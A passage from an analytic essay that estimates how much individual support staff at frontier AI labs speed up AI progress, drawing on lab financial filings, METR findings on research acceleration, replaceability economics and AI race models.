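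Multiplying 14 minutes by the number of years the office manager stays would also be a mistake, because ideas may get harder to find as a field advances. An employee who helps a lab reach the easy ideas sooner also brings it to the hard ones sooner. Cunningham and colleagues model this by adapting a standard economic theory of innovation. In their rough calibration, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year, which implies that 1% more effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient in the long run.

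If the office manager permanently adds 0.0027% to the lab's research effort, its algorithms eventually become 0.0027% better than they would have been. With efficiency tripling each year, that equals about 13 minutes of progress. Her effect builds towards this total but doesn't exceed it, however long she stays.

### The "one in 6,000" argument

One of the experts surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives a shorter calculation. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities would have increased the field by one part in 6,000.

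As a share of progress, that is about 88 minutes a year, assuming that one more person adds a full share of progress without any extra computers. With a labour elasticity of 0.4, the figure falls to 35 minutes. The earlier formula gives 70 minutes for a full researcher at a lab with 3,000 research staff. The two methods give results of roughly the same size, but the conference represents the whole field and the formula covers one lab.

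The number of conference authors is also a doubtful measure of the field's size. Another expert in the same survey says that most academic machine learning does not address the obstacles to AGI. If only 1,000 of the 6,000 authors were doing work that brought AGI closer, one more person like them would add one part in 1,000 to that work. The field has grown a lot since 2021, which makes the fraction smaller.

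The expert adds that the argument doesn't apply to large labs or funders. An employee of a large lab can still use it, since she is only one person, unless her work changes what the whole lab can do. A third expert says some senior roles can greatly advance capabilities, such as fundraising or publicity that creates hype around a lab's results. An estimate of one in 6,000 is too low for the person who closes a funding round.

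The conclusion may also apply less well to support staff. The expert compared a small harm with the benefits of one more safety-minded person in the field, who might lead a new area of safety research or influence how an organisation behaves, and thought the benefits were probably much larger. An office manager contributes less to the harm than a researcher does, but most of those benefits don't come with her job.

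### Weak links and exceptional people

Other experts in the survey disagreed about whether one person's effect is small. One thought that an extra engineer or researcher usually makes little difference. Another thought that talent was so concentrated that top researchers and engineers each produced a large amount of progress on their own. If the second expert is right, an average over 3,000 people is a poor estimate of almost any individual's effect.

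Averages can also mislead when work depends on every part going right. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on how well people do each task, multiplied together. If a hundred tasks each go 99% right, the product keeps only about 37% of its full value. If one task then drops from 99% to 50%, the value falls by about half, however well people do the other ninety-nine.

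Large training runs can work this way. Reflection's run, for example, crashed because a login expired. Preventing a trivial mistake in such a system can be worth as much as a clever idea.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a milder form of the idea. It treats research as a set of complementary tasks, where extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. An employee's effect therefore depends on whether the lab is short of what she produces. Suppose a shipment of chips would raise R&D compute by 10%, and a purchasing manager gets it running a month early. With a compute elasticity of 0.6, that saves nearly two days, about 180 times the office manager's 14 minutes. Getting the chips early saves no time if they would have sat waiting for electricity.

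Payroll is a weak link too, but a lab could pay people late without losing any research already done. Rare breakdowns can still matter more than everyday help. Suppose a good office manager has a 2% chance each year of preventing an accident, such as a flood or a failed building inspection, that would have stopped all research for two days. On average that saves 58 minutes a year, four times the saving from the hours she frees. Her estimate of her own effect should therefore include the stoppages she might prevent as well as the time she saves.

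The estimates vary even more if some researchers are much more productive than others. If 300 of the 3,000 researchers produce half the lab's progress, each of them contributes as much as five average researchers, and each of the others contributes a little over half as much as one. The office manager would then bring progress forward by 70 minutes a year if all the time she saves is the top group's, and by about 8 minutes if it is all the other researchers'. A recruiter who attracts one exceptional researcher might speed up research more than years of ordinary office work would, but most recruiters won't do this, and those who do may not find out until years later.

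### When AI does part of the research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, which changes how much an hour of a researcher's time contributes and how many researchers a lab effectively has. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Research did not speed up eightfold. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the independent AI evaluator METR, attributes this to bottlenecks, because faster coding can raise output only so far if other work strictly limits progress.

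For example, suppose an engineer used to spend half her time coding and half deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If coding becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, she finishes a project in 56% of the time, or about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she would only double her pace. On these assumptions, if her code output rose eightfold, much of the extra code would have to add little to research.

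In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI increased their productivity by a factor of 1.4 to 2, while Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate.

METR has also tried to measure the change from inside a lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main measure, an index of test scores, gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

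Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other labs lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders can't check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold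 for automated research.

A month earlier, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, had found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research from start to finish. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in October 2026. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

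The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, where AI helps most, while Google considered the whole research process. The labs may also differ in how heavily they use AI. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 once other labs' models are included, so it is better evidence that the pace has changed at Anthropic than across the industry.

AI could raise or lower the estimate for the office manager. If AI systems do as much research as another 3,000 people would, and do the same kind of work, the 32 hours she frees are a smaller share of the total, and her estimate falls from 14 minutes to 7. But if nearly every code change still has to wait for a person, researchers' attention is the scarce input, and each hour she frees speeds up research more than before. Google's 88% suggests that people were still a bottleneck there in October.

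The reliability engineer's effect more clearly increases, because AI systems that do research run on chips. When he keeps a cluster working, he now keeps those systems working too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

AI assistance can also multiply a small contribution, because if someone helps a lab build a slightly better model, that model helps build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Using the generous fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, they put the actual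 gain at about 9% per point.

At 9%, each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large (9/15), so the total is about 2.5 times the original improvement. The office manager's eventual 13 minutes would become a little over half an hour. Cunningham and colleagues think the percentage is rising. At 12%, the total would be 5 times the original, and at 15% it would grow without limit. Even a small early contribution could then matter much more than estimated here, at least until a shortage of chips, data or electricity slowed the process.

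## Estimating what extra revenue or savings buy

Some support work saves researchers no time. A salesperson signs a customer, a purchasing manager gets a cheaper contract, or a lawyer closes a funding round without a dispute. Each leaves the lab with more cash, and the lab may spend some of it on R&D compute. The estimate is like the one for the cluster reliability engineer, with one more step to turn money into computing power:

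speed-up = compute elasticity × (extra cash × share spent on R&D compute ÷ R&D compute budget)

Suppose the lab has an extra $5 million a year because of a salesperson's work, and it spends half of that on R&D compute. Its R&D compute budget is $20 billion, and the compute elasticity is again 0.6. Her work then adds $2.5 million of R&D compute, or 1/8,000 of the budget. Research goes 0.0075% faster, which brings a year's progress forward by about 40 minutes.

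These inputs are illustrative, but they allow a comparison with the other jobs. The office manager saved researchers time, which brought progress forward by 14 minutes a year. If she also cuts the office rent by $200,000 a year, she adds less than two minutes. The reliability engineer who raises usable compute by 0.1% does as much for research as someone who brings in $40 million a year.

### What the labs earn and spend

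Anthropic's share filing and its amendments contain the most detailed public accounts of a frontier lab. The company took in $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra. That was 58% of revenue, as Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, and more than the company had spent on computing in the previous six months.

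Only part of that bill is R&D compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. If research took two thirds of the third-quarter bill, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on R&D compute. The figure could be lower, because the company may have rented some of the extra machines to serve customers.

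OpenAI's accounts are less detailed. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) draws on audited documents that the Financial Times also checked. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports of the company's projections.

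| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $13.1 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $9.7 billion | $34.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| R&D compute (estimated) | $4.1 billion | $10.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| R&D compute as a share of expenses | 42% | 31% | 38% |
| Progress from $5 million, half of it spent on R&D compute | 3.2 hours | 74 minutes | 30 minutes |

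The last row uses yearly budgets, so it multiplies the 2026 quarter by four. The budget has grown so fast that $5 million buys much less research than it did a year ago. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. The estimate therefore needs the current budget, and a contract worth $5 million every year may not buy the same amount of progress each year.

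Half is also a little high for the share that goes to R&D compute. The labs spend closer to 40% on average, which would reduce the 40 minutes to 32.

### Sales, savings and very large contracts

A $5 million sale leaves the lab with less than $5 million in cash, because it has to pay to run its models for the customer. Downing estimates that Anthropic spent less than 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on this in the first half of 2026. In 2025 it spent about 60 cents, according to Epoch AI's figures.

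Resellers also keep a share of what customers pay. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A lab might therefore keep $4 million or less of the $5 million a salesperson brings in, while a purchasing manager who gets $5 million off a supplier's price saves the lab the full amount.

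A few people work on contracts large enough to bring progress forward by an estimated several days. Fried reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each. If the company keeps four fifths of that as cash and spends half the cash on R&D compute, the revenue from one such customer brings progress forward by about a week.

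Purchasing can matter as much. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo. A negotiator who cut that price by 0.1% would save $121 million. That would be worth about 16 hours of progress in total if the R&D compute budget stayed at $20 billion. Teams negotiate such contracts, so one person's share would be smaller.

### Cash limits and chip limits

All these figures depend on the lab being able to turn extra money into extra computing power. If the lab is short of chips, electricity or time, more money may add very little computing power.

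Anthropic has plenty of cash. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company had raised about $141 billion and still held about $131 billion, roughly 26,000 times the salesperson's $5 million. Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

In November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares to the public at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The banks handling the sale would also have an option to buy up to about 124 million more shares.

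Labs can also borrow to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, lenders promised $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic would lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are deployed, agreed to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries a higher interest rate.

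Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier computing in the near term. Sites with power are harder to get, because a developer needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment as well as land.

The Information concluded instead that capital is the main bottleneck, based on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, who are closer to the building work. Both views could be right about different companies, because a cloud company has to pay for machines before it can rent them out, while a lab with $131 billion can wait for somebody else to build them.

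Despite the chip shortage, Anthropic could still buy computing power quickly. Between July and September, it paid $5.0 billion for computing power under short-term contracts. Nolan reports that this power "currently costs significantly more" than power bought years ahead. If the short-term price is double the long-term price, the salesperson's 40 minutes fall to 20.

A rich lab can also outbid other users for chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If Anthropic outbids a bank, more computing power goes into frontier research. If it outbids OpenAI, Anthropic speeds up and OpenAI slows down, so the race as a whole may hardly change.

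When chips are scarce, a sale can even slow research for a while. Suppose the salesperson's new customer needs $1 million of computing power a year, and the lab can only provide it by taking machines from researchers. Research then loses about 16 minutes a year until the lab can use the money to get more chips.

An engineer who makes models cheaper to run has the opposite effect. If serving customers takes a third of a $40 billion computing bill, a 1% saving frees machines worth about $130 million a year. If half of them go to research, progress comes about 17 hours sooner. The lab needs no new chips or electricity for this, so a shortage wouldn't change the estimate much. This effect makes some product engineering jobs much more important to capabilities than their place on the money route suggests.

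### Why a rich lab still needs revenue

Anthropic's cash looks small next to its spending commitments, which the amended filing lists at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030, and that the company has told investors it needs "significant" revenue growth to pay.

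These promises are hard to undo. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven computing contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that. One exception is a deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion, which Fried notes either company can end with 90 days' notice. But many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and could leave.

The lab therefore has to decide how much computing power to order before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too much, it could go bankrupt. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that very small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes a year or two later, according to the investment site 24/7 Wall St. (2026). So a salesperson who makes future revenue look larger or safer can affect the next order for chips even when the lab has plenty of cash.

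Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the two grow in proportion, $5 million of lasting yearly revenue supports about $66 million of commitments. Half of that, or nearly $8 million a year, would fall due by the end of 2030. If two thirds of the yearly amount goes to research, the salesperson might add a little over $5 million of R&D compute a year instead of $2.5 million. This rough calculation would raise the estimate from 40 minutes to about 80.

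The larger figure replaces the 40 minutes rather than adding to them, because her revenue helps pay for those same commitments. It applies only to revenue that managers expect to last. Managers sign bigger contracts in response to total revenue, so each customer contributes to that decision even though no single customer would prompt it.

Extra revenue can also help a lab raise more from investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). By February its revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year, so investors were paying up to 34 times annual revenue. At that multiple, one more customer worth $5 million a year would have raised the company's value by $170 million. Selling the same share of the company, about 14%, would then have raised another $24 million. With half of that spent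 on R&D compute and the same $20 billion budget, research would have made a one-time gain of about three hours.

That is probably too generous, since investors care more about expected growth than any one contract, and a lab with enough money might sell fewer shares instead. But OpenAI spent 2.6 times its revenue in 2025. At such a lab, investors pay for much of the research, and someone who makes a funding round larger or faster may advance capabilities more than someone who sells the product.

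Extra revenue or savings take time to affect the models. In Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip deal, lenders expected to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the machines arrived. Building a new data centre can take longer. If a sale made today adds chips only in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2027, the sale will not have sped up AGI unless the lab used the money for short-term computing power in the meantime.

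### When does help free money for training?

Whether helping a lab frees money for training models depends on how its managers set budgets. People often say that any help does, because resources are fungible, meaning that money or effort given for one purpose frees resources for another. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about aid to terrorist groups.

The argument works best for a lab that wants more R&D compute and could buy it if it had more money. OpenAI in 2025 probably fits, because it was losing money and spending heavily on research, so a dollar saved on auditors could go towards chips. The argument also works for a richer lab deciding how much compute to order for the next three years, if the extra revenue or savings last that long.

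The estimate fails when the savings aren't spent on chips. If an office manager spends $50,000 less on furniture and her department spends it on better lunches, none of the money goes to training. The same is true if the lab keeps the money in the bank because it has already bought all the computing power it can get.

It also fails when the help pays for something the lab would not otherwise have funded. Suppose a charity gives a lab's safety team $1 million for a project. The gift frees $1 million for other uses only if the lab had planned to pay for the project itself.

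The safety team's operations manager can apply the same test to money she saves the team. If she finds $1 million of waste in the team's computing bill and the team keeps the money, it can do more safety research. If the finance department takes the money back and spends it on research in the usual proportions, very little of it will go to safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). She might therefore ask who controls unspent money before counting her savings as a contribution to safety.

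Even when a lab can move money freely between uses, the sums are often tiny. A receptionist who saves the lab $5,000 a year brings progress forward by between two and three seconds, under the same assumptions used for the salesperson's $5 million.

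## What would happen if someone else took the job

The estimates so far include everything each employee's work makes possible. But if the payroll and office manager turned the job down, the lab would probably hire someone else, who would pay the same researchers on the same day. An employee is replaceable to the extent that someone else would do the same work equally well if that employee declined the job. The more replaceable an employee is, the smaller their counterfactual contribution.

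### The argument and the retreat from it

MacAskill (2013), a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives the academic version of the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines Sophie, a doctor whose work for a charity saves ten lives a week. If she turned the post down, a slightly less efficient doctor would save nine, so by taking it she saves only one more life a week than her replacement would.

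MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, the company probably emits no more carbon dioxide than it would with another engineer in her place. It may emit less, because she cares about the climate and the other engineer probably wouldn't. 80,000 Hours makes much the same argument about bankers in an early post, *The replaceability effect*, but acknowledges that some harm remains.

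Both versions of the argument depend on donations. Sophie takes the petrochemical job to give away much of her salary, which the other engineer wouldn't do, and the banker gives away half of his. The harm looks small because someone else would do the job anyway, and the benefit comes from the donations. A payroll manager who keeps her salary can argue that the harm is small, but she can't claim that benefit.

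80,000 Hours later apologised for sometimes presenting the idea of replaceability too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives several reasons for caution. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the next one. The person who loses out does something else instead, which also has effects. And even if someone else would have done half the harm anyway, taking the job still adds the other half, which is large if the total harm is large.

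Any comparison with a replacement also leaves out some harms. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* lists damage to one's reputation and character, and the signal to other people that such work is acceptable. The early post on bankers had dismissed the signal, arguing that another person's choice of job influences hardly anyone. According to the later article, the signal matters most for people with a large network or a public platform. That could describe a well-known engineer, but probably not an office manager.

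In its current guide to jobs at frontier labs, 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. It also makes the points mentioned earlier about scarce talent and the moral case for refusing, and argues that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight.

The point about offers is right, but it leaves open how much better the chosen candidate is. In a field of forty good payroll managers, the top two may be almost the same. The difficulty of modelling replacement is also a weak reason to ignore it. Ben Kuhn is sceptical of replaceability, but a commenter on one of his essays argued that being unable to predict what an employer would do doesn't mean that taking the job adds one whole person to the work. The commenter thought supply and demand was a better starting point.

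### How many jobs does one more worker create?

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many more jobs of a given kind exist, on average, because one more person is willing to do them. In a competitive market, the answer is:

additional jobs = D ÷ (D + S)

D is the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers increase their staff when pay falls by 1%. S is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage of workers who leave for other work when pay falls by 1%.

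Suppose 1,000 people do a certain kind of work, D is 0.5 and S is 1. When one more person offers to do it, pay falls slightly. If pay fell by 1%, employers would create 5 posts and 10 people would leave, making room for 15 newcomers. One newcomer therefore lowers pay by only a fifteenth of 1%. On average, employers then create a third of a post and two thirds of a person leaves, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance of one extra job.

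The result always lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 if the two elasticities are equal. Kuhn uses the same ratio in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, and in the comments Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours puts the typical figure between 0.2 and 0.8.

Economists have measured these elasticities for few individual occupations, so it is hard to be more precise. 80,000 Hours cites estimates of S for nurses at individual hospitals that range from 0.1 to 3.8. With D at 0.5, an S of 0.1 implies 0.83 of an extra job, and an S of 3.8 implies 0.12. Because the estimates for nurses vary this much, a precise figure for cluster engineers deserves little trust.

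The formula also counts jobs across the whole market, not at one company. A payroll manager can work for almost any employer, so if she adds a third of a job, it will almost certainly be somewhere other than a frontier lab. Plenty of people would do payroll for the lab at the going rate, so for the lab S is very large and the number of extra jobs is close to zero. The lab also needs only so many payroll managers, and wouldn't hire a second one just because pay had fallen by a few dollars.

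The market for people who can keep tens of thousands of GPUs running is different. Few people have done this work, and those who enjoy it may not leave over a small pay cut, so S is low. The lab may also hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn calls this threshold hiring and gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example. If D is 2 and S is 0.5, one more willing engineer adds 0.8 of a job.

That figure may be too high for two reasons. First, as the same commenter on Kuhn's essay pointed out, an employer can move the threshold, so a lab that several excellent engineers have joined may become pickier about the next one. Second, demand for specialists may respond little to pay, because a lab that can't train models without them will pay whatever it must. If D is 0.5 rather than 2, the figure falls to a half.

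Public evidence from the labs is indirect. OpenAI's offer of up to $490,000 a year for a job like the reliability engineer's suggests that such people are scarce, but such pay also attracts applicants. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Growth like that means many open posts, some of which may stay empty for a while, but it also means that the labs were finding people.

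An applicant can learn more about how replaceable she is by asking how long the post has been open, how many people reached the final round, and what the lab would do if she said no. She is hard to replace if the lab has interviewed for eight months and would start again, but not if it has a runner-up waiting.

### Putting replacement into the estimate

With the answers to those questions, the gross estimates can be turned into rough counterfactual ones. For the first year in a job:

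counterfactual contribution = (share of the year the post would stay empty × gross contribution) + (rest of the year × gap between this person and the replacement)

The payroll and office manager saved researchers 32 hours a month, which brought a year's progress forward by about 14 minutes. If the runner-up could have started on the same day and saved them 28 hours a month, then the manager taking the job saved only four extra hours a month, which brought a year's progress forward by less than two minutes.

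The reliability engineer raised usable compute by 0.1%, worth about five hours a year. Suppose the post would otherwise stay empty for three months, and the next engineer would manage 0.08%. In the first year, he contributes about 1.3 hours by doing the work when nobody else would have, and 0.8 hours by doing it better afterwards. That makes roughly two hours, followed by one hour in each later year. His contribution is a much larger share of his gross effect than hers is of her own.

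If the safety team's operations manager left, who replaced her could matter more than how long the job stayed empty. Someone equally efficient who doesn't care about safety might give way more easily in arguments over computing time, and the team would do less research. So it could be hard to find someone who would advocate for the team as well as she does, even if her administrative work would be easy to hand over.

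### Where does the other candidate go?

A runner-up who misses out on the lab job takes another one, perhaps displacing someone else, who also moves on. Tracing this chain to its end is hopeless, but the runner-up's next job often matters most, along with the job the successful candidate would otherwise have done.

Suppose an engineer, Ana, has an offer from a lab, and Ben is the lab's second choice. The table compares what happens if Ana accepts with what happens if she declines and Ben gets the job.

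| If Ana declined, she would work at | If Ben missed out, he would work at | Effect of Ana accepting on total staff at frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| A bank | A bank | None |
| A bank | A rival lab | One more person |
| A rival lab | A bank | One fewer, until the rival replaces her |
| A rival lab | A rival lab | None |

In the second row, Ana's lab seems to gain only a slightly better engineer, but the labs together gain an extra engineer because Ben goes to a competitor. This is much more likely for cluster engineers than for payroll managers, since the runner-up for a payroll job could go to any kind of company. In the third row, Ana moves from one lab to another and keeps Ben out of the industry, at least until her previous lab fills her old job.

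If an operations manager takes a job on a safety team, the runner-up may go to a different safety organisation. The manager's decision can then benefit safety work in both places.

A lab might also give the work to AI agents instead of Ben. The staff study described earlier suggests that Anthropic already does this with some clerical work. 凤凰网 reported from the same study that hiring for junior technical jobs had clearly shrunk. But technical teams' share of the workforce also fell, so non-technical staff as a whole grew faster than technical staff. Agents seem to be limiting how many clerks Anthropic needs rather than replacing its support staff in general.

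Automation can make the counterfactual contribution very small, because it can also save the lab money. Suppose agents would do the office manager's work about as well as the runner-up, for $20,000 a year instead of a $150,000 salary. If she declines, researchers lose the same four hours a month, but the lab saves $130,000 a year, which buys about a minute of progress on the earlier estimates for cash. So taking the job advances the lab by less than a minute a year, and if the agents were as good as she is, taking it would slow the lab down.

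The cluster reliability engineer is safer from this for now. Software already handles most failures in some training runs, but somebody has to write that software and deal with the other failures. If agents learn to do that too, his contribution will last only until they take over, so it would be wrong to count it for a whole career.

### When does speeding up one lab speed up the race?

All these figures concern one lab. AGI first arrives when the fastest lab gets there, so a small speed-up at a lab that finishes second doesn't change the date. If rivals don't react and no ideas or staff pass between labs, the expected effect is:

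change in the date of the first AGI = chance that this lab gets there first × its speed-up

With three evenly matched labs, the chance is one in three. That cuts the reliability engineer's two hours in the first year to about 40 minutes, and the office manager's two minutes to about 35 seconds.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the same idea with two firms. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady pace. Once the frontier passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm decides at every moment how fast to advance its capability.

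If the risk is low, both firms race at full speed. If it is high, they can hold back without a government telling them to. The leading firm gets a certain distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps racing. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

A support worker's effect therefore depends on what the leading firm is doing. If the leader is racing at full speed, running its cluster better advances the frontier. If it has chosen to pause, extra research capacity has no effect until it resumes. Helping the follower doesn't advance the frontier at first, but it lets the follower catch up sooner. Once the two firms are level, both pause if they are near the safety threshold, and both race if they are far above it.

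People were seriously discussing a pause in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" that September, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported him. But these statements don't bind any lab, and an applicant should assume that the leading labs are racing until one of them visibly slows down.

**Who leads the race can matter even when the date AGI arrives doesn't.** In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. All teams have the same level of enmity, which is how much they mind losing. At 0,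 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6, which is its lead divided by enmity. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, giving it a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success it values half as much as its own, so the two options are worth the same to it. It therefore gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake the leader.

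In this model, work that adds 0.01 to the leader's capability raises the leader's safety level to 0.62. The same work for the runner-up lowers the leader's safety level to 0.58, because the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead. An engineer at the second-placed lab therefore makes the modeled outcome more dangerous even if that lab never wins. Adding competitors usually increases the danger too. In one version, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%, so keeping a weak lab in the race can do harm.

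But the model describes who wins the race and how carefully, not how soon, so it leaves out the harm from having less time to prepare. It also assumes that a lab that is well ahead will use its lead for safety, though a real lab might use it to go faster.

Helping one lab pull ahead could make its rivals less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. Because this was a game, it is better evidence that falling behind tempts people to neglect safety than of what OpenAI or Google would do.

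**Would rivals react to a small speed-up?** Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, a lab a full year ahead of two level rivals wins only 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. By the same calculation, a two-hour lead would change its odds by about one part in 5,000. In Gan's main scenario, rivals don't react at all to very small changes in one lab's pace. With a larger or smaller prize, they might go slightly faster or slower.

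Unlike Fudenberg and Koh, Gan also treats each lab's most advanced model as a source of risk, so speeding up a lab in second or third place adds danger even though the date of the first AGI stays the same. That seems right if each lab could lose control of its own system. But if only the first AGI matters, because it changes the world before the others are ready, the leader's pace matters most.

A trailing lab's ideas can also advance the state of the art. 80,000 Hours notes that progress at one company may speed up others through leaks, published findings or pressure to race. An engineer who publishes a better method for recovering failed runs can help any lab that reads about it.

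### When labs compete for the same chips and people

In the same note, the 80,000 Hours guide also makes the opposite point, that labs compete for limited computing power, talent and investment, so one lab's gain may be another's loss. Whether that happens depends more on the job than on the lab.

The reliability engineer who gets more training out of his lab's existing machines takes nothing from anyone else, but a purchasing manager who outbids a rival lab for chips leaves it with fewer. Recruiters can do either. The recruiter in the earlier estimate got ten researchers to start two months early, which sped up her lab by about two hours a year. If six of them came from rival labs, which then had to do without them for those two months, the labs together gained only the extra work of the other four, a speedup of about 50 minutes.

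Moving people can still affect the frontier if they go from a trailing lab to the leader, and they may bring ideas with them. Labs can also speed up even when the supply of chips and people is fixed. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which labs put more emphasis on speed when the same resources are divided among more of them. A salesperson who wins a customer from the leading lab might add nothing to the industry's revenue but keep a weaker competitor in the race.

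### What could a collective refusal do?

One payroll manager who refuses a job at a lab barely affects it. Would it be different if everyone who worried about AI refused?

80,000 Hours' *Collective Action* (2012) describes a version of this problem in which a group of graduates all consider working in a harmful industry in order to donate. Each of them reasons correctly that one more recruit does little harm, so they all join, although they would all prefer that nobody did. The post answers that real people don't all decide at once, and that they can talk to each other, see how many have already joined, and change their plans.

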